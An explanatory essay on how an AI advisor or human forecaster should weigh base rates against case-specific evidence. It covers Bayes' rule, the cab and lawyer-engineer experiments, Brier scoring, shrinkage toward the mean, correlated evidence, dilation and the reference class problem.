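# When an AI advisor should anchor on base rates over case-specific evidence

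## What are base rates and case-specific evidence, and how are they combined?

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a set of similar cases. Almost any prediction about a single person, business or event has to combine a base rate with evidence specific to that case. Psychologists have warned since at least the 1950s that people do this poorly, though they have long disagreed about how poorly. AI systems now make such predictions too, including language models, which answer in words, and statistical risk tools, which turn the facts in a file into a score. The same definitions and arithmetic apply to both.

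Suppose a woman asks a language model how likely it is that the restaurant she is about to open will still be in business in three years. She mentions that she has run two successful kitchens and has a year's rent in the bank. Those details alone suggest that she will do well. Restaurants in general have a less encouraging record, but it is much better than its reputation. *Only the Bad Die Young* (Luo and Stark, 2014) used two decades of US government records on about 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in eight western states. About 17 percent of new restaurants failed in their first year, and the median restaurant lasted about four and a half years, so three-year survival lies between 50 and 83 percent. A 2003 television advertisement put the first-year failure rate at 90 percent. An advisor that relied on that figure would start from an estimate of survival that was far too low.

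The restaurants that Luo and Stark counted form a reference class, the set of similar cases that supplies the base rate. Case-specific evidence is whatever else the advisor knows about this restaurant, such as the owner's experience and savings. The same fact can belong to either category. For example, Luo and Stark also found a median life of 3.75 years among restaurants that opened with five or fewer employees. If the advisor uses this narrower group, staff size becomes part of the reference class and is no longer case-specific evidence. Any restaurant belongs to many reference classes, and choosing among them is hard.

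Forecasters call an estimate based on the record of similar cases the outside view, and an estimate based on the details of the current case the inside view. The outside view alone gives every new restaurant the same estimate. The inside view alone has a worse defect because it provides no starting estimate. Two successful kitchens are a good sign, but you can't tell how likely success is without an estimate to adjust.

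### Bayes' rule and the cab problem

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, answers that question. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 75 percent is the same thing as odds of 3 to 1, because the event happens three times for every time it does not. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

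The prior odds express how probable the hypothesis is before considering the evidence, and here they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The posterior odds express how probable the hypothesis is after considering the evidence.

Suppose 60 percent of restaurants survive three years, which gives prior odds of 3 to 2. Suppose also that owners whose restaurants survive are twice as likely to have run a kitchen before as owners whose restaurants fail. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1 and the estimate rises to 75 percent. Her experience raises the estimate only because it is more common among owners whose restaurants survive. If nearly everyone who opens a restaurant has run a kitchen before, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her experience should hardly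 change the estimate.

The best-known exercise of this kind is the cab problem. For *Causal Schemata in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1977) gave slightly different versions of it to several hundred people. In a city where 85 percent of the cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says that it was Blue. The court tests the witness under similar conditions, with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and finds that he names the right colour 80 percent of the time. Participants had to estimate the probability that the cab was Blue.

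The prior odds that the cab was Blue are 15 to 85. The witness says "Blue" for 80 percent of Blue cabs and 20 percent of Green ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4.

(15/85) × 4 = 60/85 = 12/17

Odds of 12 to 17 are a probability of 12/29, or about 41 percent, so the cab was more likely Green than Blue despite the testimony. The witness would have to be right 85 percent of the time for the two colors to be equally likely.

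Most people find this hard to accept, and the most common answer, which was also the median, was 80 percent. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, sets out the argument that leads them there, which is that because the witness is right 80 percent of the time, this identification has an 80 percent chance of being right. The argument fails because we know which colour he named, and it was the rare one. Out of every 100 cabs on the street, he will call 12 of the 15 Blue ones "Blue", and he will also call 17 of the 85 Green ones "Blue". So he is right 12 times in 29 when he says "Blue" and about 96 percent of the time when he says "Green". He says "Green" far more often, so his overall accuracy is still 80 percent. In the court's test half the cabs were Blue, so he was right 80 percent of the time when he said "Blue", but that figure doesn't apply to a street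 with a different mix of cabs.

Of the 52 people who answered Bar-Hillel's own version, 36 percent gave exactly 80 percent, and only about 10 percent gave an answer near 41 percent. Putting the witness first, swapping the colours, or replacing the numbers with phrases like "most of the cabs" made no difference. When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out, almost everyone correctly answered 15 percent, so people can understand a base rate. Bar-Hillel concluded that people set the base rate aside because they think it is irrelevant once they have evidence about the particular cab.

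Answers did change when Tversky and Kahneman told another group that the two companies were the same size but that Green cabs accounted for 85 percent of the city's accidents. The arithmetic is identical, yet the share of people who answered 80 percent fell from 45 to 18 percent, and the median answer dropped to 55 percent. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people infer a cause from the accident rate, reckless Green drivers, and apply it to each Green cab, but infer nothing about any one cab from the number of cabs each company has.

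I̶t is fair to add that the second version is also the better-posed problem.

The share of cabs of each colour is the right prior only if Blue and Green drivers are equally likely to hit someone and flee, which the original wording leaves the reader to assume. Some people who discounted that share may therefore have had a reason, but it doesn't justify the answer of 80 percent, which is correct only if the two colours were equally likely to begin with.

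### The lawyer-engineer experiment

The cab problem gives its case-specific evidence as a number, but most such evidence comes as a description. In the classic experiment on descriptions, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave two groups the same five short personality sketches. One group of 85 people read that the sketches were chosen at random from a set describing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The other group, of 86, read that the set described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants estimated how likely it was that Jack was an engineer.

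Nobody can say exactly how strongly a taste for mathematical puzzles suggests engineering, but the comparison doesn't depend on knowing this. The likelihood ratio of Jack's sketch is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides the second group's odds by the first's. The result should equal the ratio of the prior odds, 70/30 divided by 30/70, which is 5.44. If the first group gives Jack a 50 percent chance of being an engineer, the second should give him about 84 percent.

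The actual averages over all five sketches were 50 percent for the first group and 55 percent for the second. In odds, the second group's answer was about 1.2 times the first group's, while Bayes' rule requires 5.44 times. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, so the base rate did have an effect, though a small one.

The answers to two other questions in the same experiment are more informative than the averages. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, people gave the base rate, 30 percent in one group and 70 percent in the other. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a description that was meant to be useless, of a man called Dick who is 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, so the right answers are still 30 and 70 percent. The median answer was 50 percent in both groups, which suggests that people ignored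 the base rate once they had a description, even a useless one.

People will do this even with evidence they distrust. In another study from the same paper, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", based on projective tests (personality tests in which people interpret vague images), and ranked the fields he might be studying. Over 95 percent thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that the latter was about three times as common. The students' median guess was that predictions from such tests identify the right field only 23 percent of the time.

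*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes a much larger rerun of the Jack question and shows milder neglect of the base rate. The average answer was 52 percent with 30 engineers in the set and 68 percent with 70, and the gap was slightly wider when the question was repeated in a later wave. In odds, the second figure is about twice the first. That ratio is well above the one from 1973, though the comparison is rough because the older figure averages five sketches. It is also well below the 5.44 that Bayes' rule requires. These people used the base rate but gave it less weight than the rule requires, which is what base-rate neglect means in its careful sense.

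### How general is the error?

The careless version of the claim, that people simply ignore base rates, has held up less well. In a literature review, *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) wrote, "We have been oversold on the base rate fallacy." Koehler's empirical objection was that people almost always use base rates to some degree, depending on the structure of the task and how they represent it to themselves. The normative objection was that few real tasks fit the simple Bayesian template without ambiguity, so experimenters are often too quick to call an answer wrong.

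The first complaint seems right, and the 1973 experiment already supports it, since the base rate had a small effect there. But it only counts against the careless version of the claim. The second is harder to assess in general. It has some force against the cab problem and less against the lawyer-engineer experiment, where subjects are told that the sketches were drawn at random. But even there, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argued in *Presentation and Content* that the random draw is crucial to whether subjects see the task as revising a probability at all. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, found the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard as useful.

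Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) offered a more constructive challenge in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. They suspected that people struggle with these problems because the information is given as percentages. In one screening problem, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, 80 percent of those with cancer test positive, and 9.6 percent of those without it also test positive. The probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer is 7.8 percent, but in an earlier study they cite, 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70 and 80 percent.

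The same facts can be stated as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies, meaning tallies of cases as a person would encounter them, without fixing in advance how many have the disease. Sixty students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, worked through 15 problems of this kind, including the cab problem. They reasoned correctly in 16 or 28 percent of answers when the problems used percentages, and in 46 or 50 percent when they used natural frequencies, depending on how much of the calculation was already done in the problem.

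This works because the counts already include the base rate. There are only 8 true positives because only 10 women had cancer, so someone can divide 8 by 103 without thinking about the base rate. The result therefore shows that people can often reach the right answer when the weighting is already built into the numbers, not that they weigh base rates properly themselves. The students' written workings also complicate the usual view that people ignore base rates. Across all versions of the problems, the most common wrong method was to report the share of people who had both the condition and the positive sign. That method uses the base rate but leaves out how often the sign appears overall, including false alarms.

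Later studies confirm that natural frequencies help, though less than earlier work suggested. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* were right 45 percent of the time with natural frequencies and 7 percent with probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) starts from a meta-analysis that found lower averages, 24 and 4 percent. Weber and colleagues found that many people who get the answer wrong convert the natural frequencies back into probabilities and then can't solve the problem.

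All these figures are averages over people, and the averages may well mislead. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, noted that almost all the evidence came from problems with very rare conditions and very accurate tests. They tested a much wider range of problems, where neglect also appeared, and fitted a model to each participant separately. The participants fell into two groups, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the pieces of information, best fitted the answers of the group that used the base rate. The other group's answers best fitted a rule that adds the pieces, each with its own weight.

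*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) reports an average weight on the base rate of 0.45, on a scale where 0 is complete neglect and 1 is Bayes' rule. If the population splits as Stengard and colleagues found, few people give the base rate a weight near that average. The 2024 results do not fit that split perfectly, because only 12 percent of individual predictions matched Bayes' rule and only 5 percent ignored the base rate completely, which leaves a great many in between. The strictness of the test may explain part of the discrepancy, since a person can be nearly Bayesian throughout and seldom hit the exact figure.

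The opposite error is over-anchoring, which means staying closer to the base rate than the evidence warrants. Psychologists who study it in experiments call it conservatism. It can occur together with base-rate neglect, because a person can discount both the base rate and the evidence. An experimenter can't tell from a single answer how someone weighed the two. For example, someone who answers 60 percent to the cab problem may have given the base rate too little weight or the witness's report too much.

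*Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure the two errors separately. People were given a bag of red and blue chips and drew a histogram of what proportion might be red, once before seeing any chips and again after seeing five. From the two histograms, the experimenters estimated how much weight each person gave to the prior and to the chips. Most people largely disregarded the prior they had just drawn, though they did so less when the experimenters supplied one. Many also gave the chips too little weight. Howe and colleagues found no systematic relation between the two errors in the same person.

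So the error is real and occurs well beyond the trick questions that made it famous, but it varies a great deal with the person and the format of the question. How language models behave is a separate empirical question.

### Scoring a forecast

In the cab problem, we can compute the right probability and compare people's answers with it. Nobody knows the right probability that a real restaurant will close, and we only learn whether it did. So to find out whether an advisor combines base rates and case evidence well, we have to score many of its forecasts against what happened.

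Calibration and discrimination both matter in forecasting, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so the event should happen in about 40 percent of the cases to which the forecaster gives a 40 percent probability. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not.

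The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

In a set of 100 loans, 10 will default. The first forecaster knows only the base rate, so it gives each loan a 10 percent chance of default. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.9², or 0.81, for each of the 10 defaults and 0.1², or 0.01, for each of the other 90 loans. The average is (8.1 + 0.9)/100, which is 0.09.

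The second forecaster reads the files, picks out 20 loans that look risky, and gives each of them a 40 percent chance of default and each of the other 80 a 2.5 percent chance. Eight of the 20 default, as do 2 of the 80. The third forecaster picks out the same 20 loans but trusts the files too much, and gives each of them a 90 percent chance of default and the rest no chance.

| Forecaster | Stated probability of default | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
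|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 10% for all 100 loans | Yes | No | 0.090 |
| Reads the files | 40% for 20 loans, 2.5% for 80 | Yes | Yes | 0.0675 |
| Reads them and overreacts | 90% for the same 20, 0% for 80 | No | Yes | 0.118 |

The third forecaster has the same insight into the loans as the second but, because of base-rate neglect, still does worse than someone who never opened a file. Any case-specific forecast on these loans has to beat a score of 0.09, and good information is not enough to do that if the forecaster overreacts to it.

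The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Suppose that the true probability is p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Not every plausible-looking score has this property. If we averaged the gaps without squaring them, a forecaster who believed each loan had a 10 percent chance of default would expect a score of 0.18 for reporting 10 percent and a lower, and so better, score of 0.10 for reporting 0. Anyone who trained or paid an advisor on that score would reward it for calling rare events impossible.

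The same formula gives the score to beat for any base rate. Someone who always states a correct base rate of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event that happens half the time, 0.09 at 10 percent and about 0.01 at 1 percent. A Brier score of 0.09 would therefore be excellent on questions that are close to coin tosses, but a forecaster could expect the same score on these loans just by stating the base rate for every loan.

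## How far should the evidence move an estimate from the base rate?

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer, but it requires a likelihood ratio that most advisors don't know. They have a base rate, a case file and an impression of the case, and they must decide how much weight to give their impression. The oldest method, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to move the estimate based on that impression partway back toward the average of the reference class.

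### Shrinking an impression toward the average

Suppose an admissions officer wants to predict a student's grades at a college where the mean grade is 3.0. The student interviews very well and strikes the officer as a 3.8 student. In past years, though, the correlation between interview impressions and later grades was only 0.3, on a scale where 0 means the impressions were useless and 1 means they were perfect. The prediction should be

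3.0 + 0.3 × (3.8 − 3.0) = 3.24

If 3.8 ranks as high among grades as this student ranks among interviewees, then past students who interviewed this well went on to average about 3.24, even though that looks low for such a good interview.

Test scores work the same way. Truman Kelley, an American statistician who studied school testing in the 1920s, gave his name to the formula:

estimate = class mean + reliability × (observed score − class mean)

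A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck on the day. If a test has a mean of 70 and a reliability of 0.6, the best estimate of the true level of someone who scores 90 is 70 + 0.6 × 20, or 82. People who score 90 are mostly good students who were also lucky that day, and the luck won't reliably recur.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, turned the same idea into a procedure for experts who have only impressions to go on. They had found that people make predictions as extreme as their impressions. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95 percent of those he has read will forecast sales in the top 5 percent, even if he admits that nobody can predict book sales. To correct this, the expert picks a reference class, estimates how outcomes vary within it, and makes an intuitive prediction.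 The expert then judges how accurate such predictions usually are, and the less accurate they are, the further he moves his own toward the class average.

Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its kind average 4,000. Few publishers know the correlation between their hunches and sales, so Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the publisher could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better. If the answer is 80 percent, doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.6 as an estimate of the correlation. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

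Kahneman and Tversky call the stand-in for the correlation crude, and it shrinks the forecast too far toward the base rate. If impressions and outcomes both follow bell curves, someone who orders 80 percent of pairs correctly has a correlation of about 0.81, which would put the forecast near 10,500. They also warn that experts tend to overrate their own accuracy because they remember the hunches that came true, which makes the forecast shrink too little. They said that nobody had systematically tested the procedure.

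Even a useful impression leaves most of the uncertainty. Under standard assumptions, the range of likely sales for one book is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its whole class, where ρ is the correlation between the publisher's hunch and actual sales. If ρ is 0.4, the factor is 0.92, so the hunch narrows the range by only 8 percent.

### How many cases is a base rate worth?

Shrinkage also works when the case has a track record of its own. Suppose suppliers of a certain kind deliver 10 percent of their orders late, and one of them has been late on 3 of its first 5 orders. One way to combine the two figures is to treat the class rate as a record of imaginary past orders, which statisticians call pseudo-counts. If the class rate is worth 20 orders, it contributes 2 late ones:

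(2 + 3) / (20 + 5) = 5/25 = 20%

This is Kelley's formula again. The supplier's own record makes up 5 of the 25 orders, so it gets a weight of 0.2, and the estimate is 10% + 0.2 × (60% − 10%) = 20%. The weight grows as the record gets longer. If the supplier's record reaches 30 late orders out of 50, the estimate becomes 32/70, or 46%.

The number 20 is not arbitrary. It depends on how much suppliers differ from one another. In the usual model, which assumes that their individual rates follow what statisticians call a beta distribution, the class rate is worth

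m(1 − m)/v − 1

cases, where m is the class rate and v is the variance of the individual rates. A value of 20 corresponds to suppliers whose late rates have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around the 10 percent average. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the class rate would be worth only 3 orders, and the same record of 3 in 5 would give 3.3/8, or 41 percent.

An advisor that knows the average of a class but not its spread doesn't know how much weight to give the average. Howe and colleagues illustrate this with two people who both expect a third of the chips in an urn to be red. One thinks the urn holds a fairly even mixture with somewhat more blue, a belief that counts as much as 6 observed chips. The other thinks nearly all the chips are the same colour, probably blue, a belief that counts as much as only three quarters of a chip. After each sees one red chip,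 the first should expect 43 percent red and the second 71 percent. (The paper prints 74 for the second, but the formula gives 71.)

### Evidence that counts for less than it seems

Separate reports or test results are easier to combine in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount.

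Suppose 10 percent of companies of some kind are hiding losses, and three analysts each report that a particular one is. Each report is three times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the analysts worked independently, the log-odds rise from −2.20 to −2.20 + 3 × 1.10 = 1.10, a probability of 75 percent. Now suppose two of the analysts copied the third. Once the third had written a report, the other two would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so treating their reports as further evidence would be double counting. The log-odds should rise only to −1.10, a probability of 25 percent.

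*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a report that estimates the probability of consciousness from many indicators, uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain the mistake of treating dependent sources as independent evidence. A man doubts a newspaper story, so he buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different papers that rely on one wire report are stronger evidence than two copies of the same paper, but weaker evidence than two papers that each sent a reporter.

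For such in-between cases there is a formula, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, take from earlier work on combining forecasts. If the errors in k reports follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the three analysts are worth 1.5 independent analysts, and the probability of hidden losses is about 37 percent. Adding more of them hardly helps, because even a hundred would be worth less than two.

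Shao and colleagues show that counting each source once, a common remedy for correlated reports, can discard real evidence. In a problem they designed for testing language models, each report is right 65 percent of the time, and three reports from the same source agree. Those reports are worth 3 independent ones when their errors are unrelated, 1.70 when the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 only when the reports are exact copies.

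Still, ignoring a correlation between pieces of evidence is usually the worse mistake, and even a small correlation matters. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives an example from political science in which researchers test an explanation against interviews and documents. If the observations are independent, together they favour the explanation by a ratio of 20.67. A correlation of only 0.02 between them cuts the ratio to 13.78, and a correlation of 0.30 cuts it to 2.21. With a base rate of 10 percent, those ratios give probabilities of 70, 60 and 20 percent.

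Evidence also deserves less weight when its strength is uncertain. Suppose a fraud detector flags 90 percent of fraudulent companies and 10 percent of honest ones if it works in this industry, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. If it doesn't work, it flags half of each, a ratio of 1. An advisor who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should average the flag rates, which gives 70 percent for fraudulent companies and 30 percent for honest ones, a ratio of about 2.33. From a base rate of 10 percent, a flag should then raise the probability of fraud to 21 percent. Averaging the two likelihood ratios instead would give a ratio of 5 and a probability of 36 percent, and assuming the detector works would give 50 percent.

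The possibility of error weakens evidence most when the evidence looks overwhelming. If a laboratory falsely reports a DNA match once in a thousand tests because of sample mix-ups, a match it reports can't have a likelihood ratio much above 1,000, even if only one person in a million shares the profile.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) generalizes the point. Someone who knows which way a piece of news points, but has only a rough idea of how strong it is, should shrink their estimate of its strength toward an intermediate value. This applies Kelley's formula to the evidence, and it means treating seemingly strong news as somewhat weaker and seemingly weak news as somewhat stronger.

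Finally, somebody may have selected the evidence the advisor sees. Suppose good restaurants get enthusiastic reviews from 60 percent of their customers and bad ones from 20 percent. One enthusiastic review picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose the owner has ten reviews and shows the advisor the best one. A good restaurant will almost certainly have at least one enthusiastic review among ten, and a bad one will have one 89 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.12, so the review, though genuine, raises a base rate of 10 percent only to about 11. But if the owner can't produce even one enthusiastic review, the odds that the restaurant is good fall by a factor of about a thousand.

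People who describe their own case to an advisor select which facts to include, usually without meaning to mislead. The advisor should ask how likely it would be to hear an account that supports the hypothesis this strongly if the hypothesis were false.

### Measuring how a judge weighs the two

The log-odds form also lets experimenters work backward from someone's answers to the weights behind them. The standard tool goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*:

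log-odds of the answer = a × log-odds of the base rate + b × log of the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the case where a, the weight on the base rate, and b, the weight on the evidence, both equal 1. A judge neglects the base rate if a is below 1 and underreacts to the evidence if b is below 1.

In the cab problem, the base rate of 15 percent has log-odds of −1.73, and the logarithm of the witness's likelihood ratio of 4 is 1.39. The common answer of 80 percent also has log-odds of 1.39, so it fits a judge who ignores the base rate (a = 0) and weights the witness's report correctly (b = 1). But it fits equally well a judge who weights the base rate correctly (a = 1) and gives the report 2.25 times its correct weight (b = 2.25).

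We can distinguish such judges by also asking them about a version of the problem where 85 percent of the cabs are Blue. The table shows how five judges would answer the original problem and this version.

| Judge | a | b | Answer when 15% are Blue | Answer when 85% are Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 41% | 96% |
| Ignores the base rate | 0 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Half-weights the base rate | 0.5 | 1 | 63% | 90% |
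| Half-weights the evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 26% | 92% |
| Half-weights both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 46% | 83% |

The judge who gives both half weight comes within five points of the right answer to the original problem, because the two errors nearly cancel. In the second version the errors add up, and the answer is 13 points too low.

The lawyer-engineer experiment changed the base rate and kept the sketches the same, so its results give a direct but rough estimate of *a*. The average answers imply that *a* was about 0.12 in 1973 and about 0.40 in the recent rerun. Because these values come from group averages, they don't describe any particular person.

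Grether's own experiments confirmed that people neglected the base rate if they were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but the evidence was less clear for the rest. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how stories shape beliefs, ran a regression of the same kind and found that in all three versions of the task, people gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs and too much to informative new signals.

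A person's value of b depends heavily on the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from, varying how much the decks differed. People overreacted when the more common suit made up less than about 60 percent of a deck, treating very weak signals as twice as strong as they were, and underreacted when the decks were more lopsided. Basketball fans predicting the winner of a hypothetical game similarly made too much of a basket in the first quarter and too little of one in the fourth.

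How strongly people react to evidence also depends on the type of question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants underreacted to signals when inferring a hidden state, such as which process was generating the data, but overreacted in the same setting when forecasting the next outcome. An advisor that passes a test on diagnosis may therefore fail one on forecasting.

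Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, points out that the regression leaves out how often the evidence itself occurs. Suppose one warning light comes on 24 times and precedes a fault 18 times, and another comes on 8 times and precedes a fault 6 times. A fault follows each light 75 percent of the time, but people tend to judge the first a better predictor because they have seen it together with a fault more often. The regression can't reveal this error because the overall frequency of the evidence cancels out in the odds.

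A value of b below 1 is an error only if the likelihood ratio in the regression is the right one. If someone has overstated that ratio, for example by treating dependent reports as independent, a judge with a low b may be correcting for it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that can make this correction deliberately. The system asks a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the latest news would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. It adds 0.5 to each rating, so that a rating of zero can't produce infinite odds, and divides the first by the second. Ratings of 8 and 2 give a ratio of 3.4. The system can then temper the ratio by raising it to a power below 1. A power of 0.5 would reduce 3.4 to about 1.8. The right power has to come from data, though, and the value in the paper was chosen on the same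 questions used to evaluate it.

### When staying near the base rate is the mistake

Most of the adjustments so far pull an estimate back toward the base rate, but doing so is not always safe. Evidence that really has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should move an estimate from a base rate of 10 percent to 99 percent, or from a base rate of 1 percent to 91 percent. A judge who half-weights this evidence, with b = 0.5, would stop at 78 percent in the first case. That leaves a 22 percent chance that the event won't happen, when the true chance is below 1 percent.

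Under the Brier score, stating the wrong probability adds the square of its distance from the right one to the expected penalty. In the analyst example, someone with a single report who ignores the base rate says 75 percent when the right answer is 25, which adds 0.25. Keeping to the 10 percent base rate despite evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 is the worse mistake. The right answer is then about 99 percent, so the added penalty is 0.79.

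People do make this mistake, or at least a mild form of it. In a survey of 21 papers on simple updating experiments, cited by Augenblick and colleagues, the economist Daniel Benjamin calls underinference "by far the dominant direction of bias". Nearly all of those experiments used fairly strong signals, and the stronger the signal, the worse the underinference. The pattern seems to hold where money is at stake, too. Augenblick and colleagues found that prices in sports betting and in options on the US stock market moved too much long before the outcome, when news is weak evidence about it, and too little near the end, when news is strong evidence. Those prices reflect traders' appetite for risk as well as their beliefs, so the experiments are clearer evidence.

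Kahneman and Tversky considered a related objection to their own procedure: an expert could object that shrunken predictions stay close to the average and will almost never identify an exceptional case. They agreed, but replied that a fallible predictor can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. This is a good reply about impressions in general, but it is weaker when one case comes with much better evidence than the others. The correlation of 0.3 in the admissions example describes interviews, so an officer who also had the student's grades from two years at another college should not keep using 0.3.

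### When a test makes the answer less certain

*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) shows that a test result can, in a sense, leave a clinician knowing less than before if nobody knows exactly how accurate the test is. A clinician following medical guidance in this position applies Bayes' rule with every accuracy that the data allow, which produces a range of probabilities. With some tests, that range includes the original probability and other values whether the result is positive or negative, so the clinician knows before testing that a single number will widen into a range. Statisticians call this dilation.

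Dilation occurs when we can't tell from the available data whether a test is useful. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. If the two add up to exactly 1, a positive result is equally common among the sick and the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the test is useless. Obradović and Ziegler prove that a test causes dilation if and only if the data are compatible both with a sum of 1 and with some other sum.

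This can happen even to tests with good reported accuracy, because researchers usually measure a new test against an older, imperfect one. In one constructed example, a new test agrees with 80 percent of the older test's positive results and 97 percent of its negative results, enough to meet benchmarks that health agencies used for rapid COVID-19 tests. But the older test misses 39 percent of sick people. Together, these figures imply that about 98 percent of the people in the study were sick. With so few healthy people, the new test's specificity could be anywhere from 27 to 100 percent. The example is extreme, and arguably nobody should approve a test based on such a study.

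Obradović and Ziegler's real case is harder to dismiss. Early in the pandemic, an influential study of 1,014 patients in Wuhan recommended chest CT scans for detecting COVID-19. The scans were positive for 580 of the 601 patients who had tested positive on a PCR test, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, and for 308 of the 413 who had tested negative. Obradović and Ziegler assume that the PCR test catches 90 percent of infections and never gives a false positive, and find that the data are consistent with dilation. For a patient with a one in three chance of being infected, their formulas give a probability between 32.8 and 41 percent after a positive scan and between 5 and 37 percent after a negative one. Both ranges include the original 33.3 percent.

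They also show that a clinician who judges each option by its worst case would do at least as well ignoring the result of such a test, and so would rather not order it, even if it were free. This depends on reasoning from the worst case. A clinician who thought every accuracy in the CT range equally likely could average them, as with the fraud detector. The estimate would then go from 33 percent to about 37 after a positive scan and 16 after a negative one, so the negative scan would be quite informative. Dilation therefore doesn't prove that the evidence is worthless, and economists have proposed other ways of updating that prevent dilation. But dilation does show that an advisor who reports only the 16 percent is relying on an assumption about the test that the data can't confirm.

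### Which should dominate?

Evidence can make an event more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the event, which are 9 to 1 at a base rate of 10 percent and 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1 percent. The class rate counts as a certain number of observations, and a case's own track record outweighs it once the record contains more than that number. In the supplier example, a supplier's record needs 21 orders to outweigh the class rate if suppliers are much alike, and 4 if they vary widely.

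The base rate should dominate when the members of the class are similar and the case has little history of its own. It should also dominate when the evidence would probably have turned up whether or not the claim it supports is true, because the sign is common, several reports repeat one source, or someone with an interest in the answer picked it out. Vivid details don't change this. A long, persuasive story about a supplier still counts as one report if it all comes from the supplier.

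Case-specific evidence should outweigh the base rate when the case has a long record, or when a reliable source reports something that would almost never happen if the hypothesis were false. An advisor should then be willing to give a probability of 95 or 99 percent, limited only by the chance that the evidence is wrong.

A forecast also has to rely on case evidence when there is hardly any base rate to use. Kahneman and Tversky's example was predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia, for which they thought there was little or no record of similar cases.

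## Which base rate applies, and when does it stop being a guide?

Most cases fit too many reference classes, unlike a cure for leukemia, which had hardly any. A 45-year-old man who applies for life insurance may also be a smoker, a roofer and a marathon runner, and each of those groups has its own death rate. The logician John Venn discussed the difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem.

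The standard advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949), is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrower class takes account of more facts about a person, so its rate should override the rate of any wider class that contains it. This works until the class is too small for reliable statistics. If we insist on people identical to that person in every way, the class is empty, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) points out, so somebody has to decide which differences to ignore.

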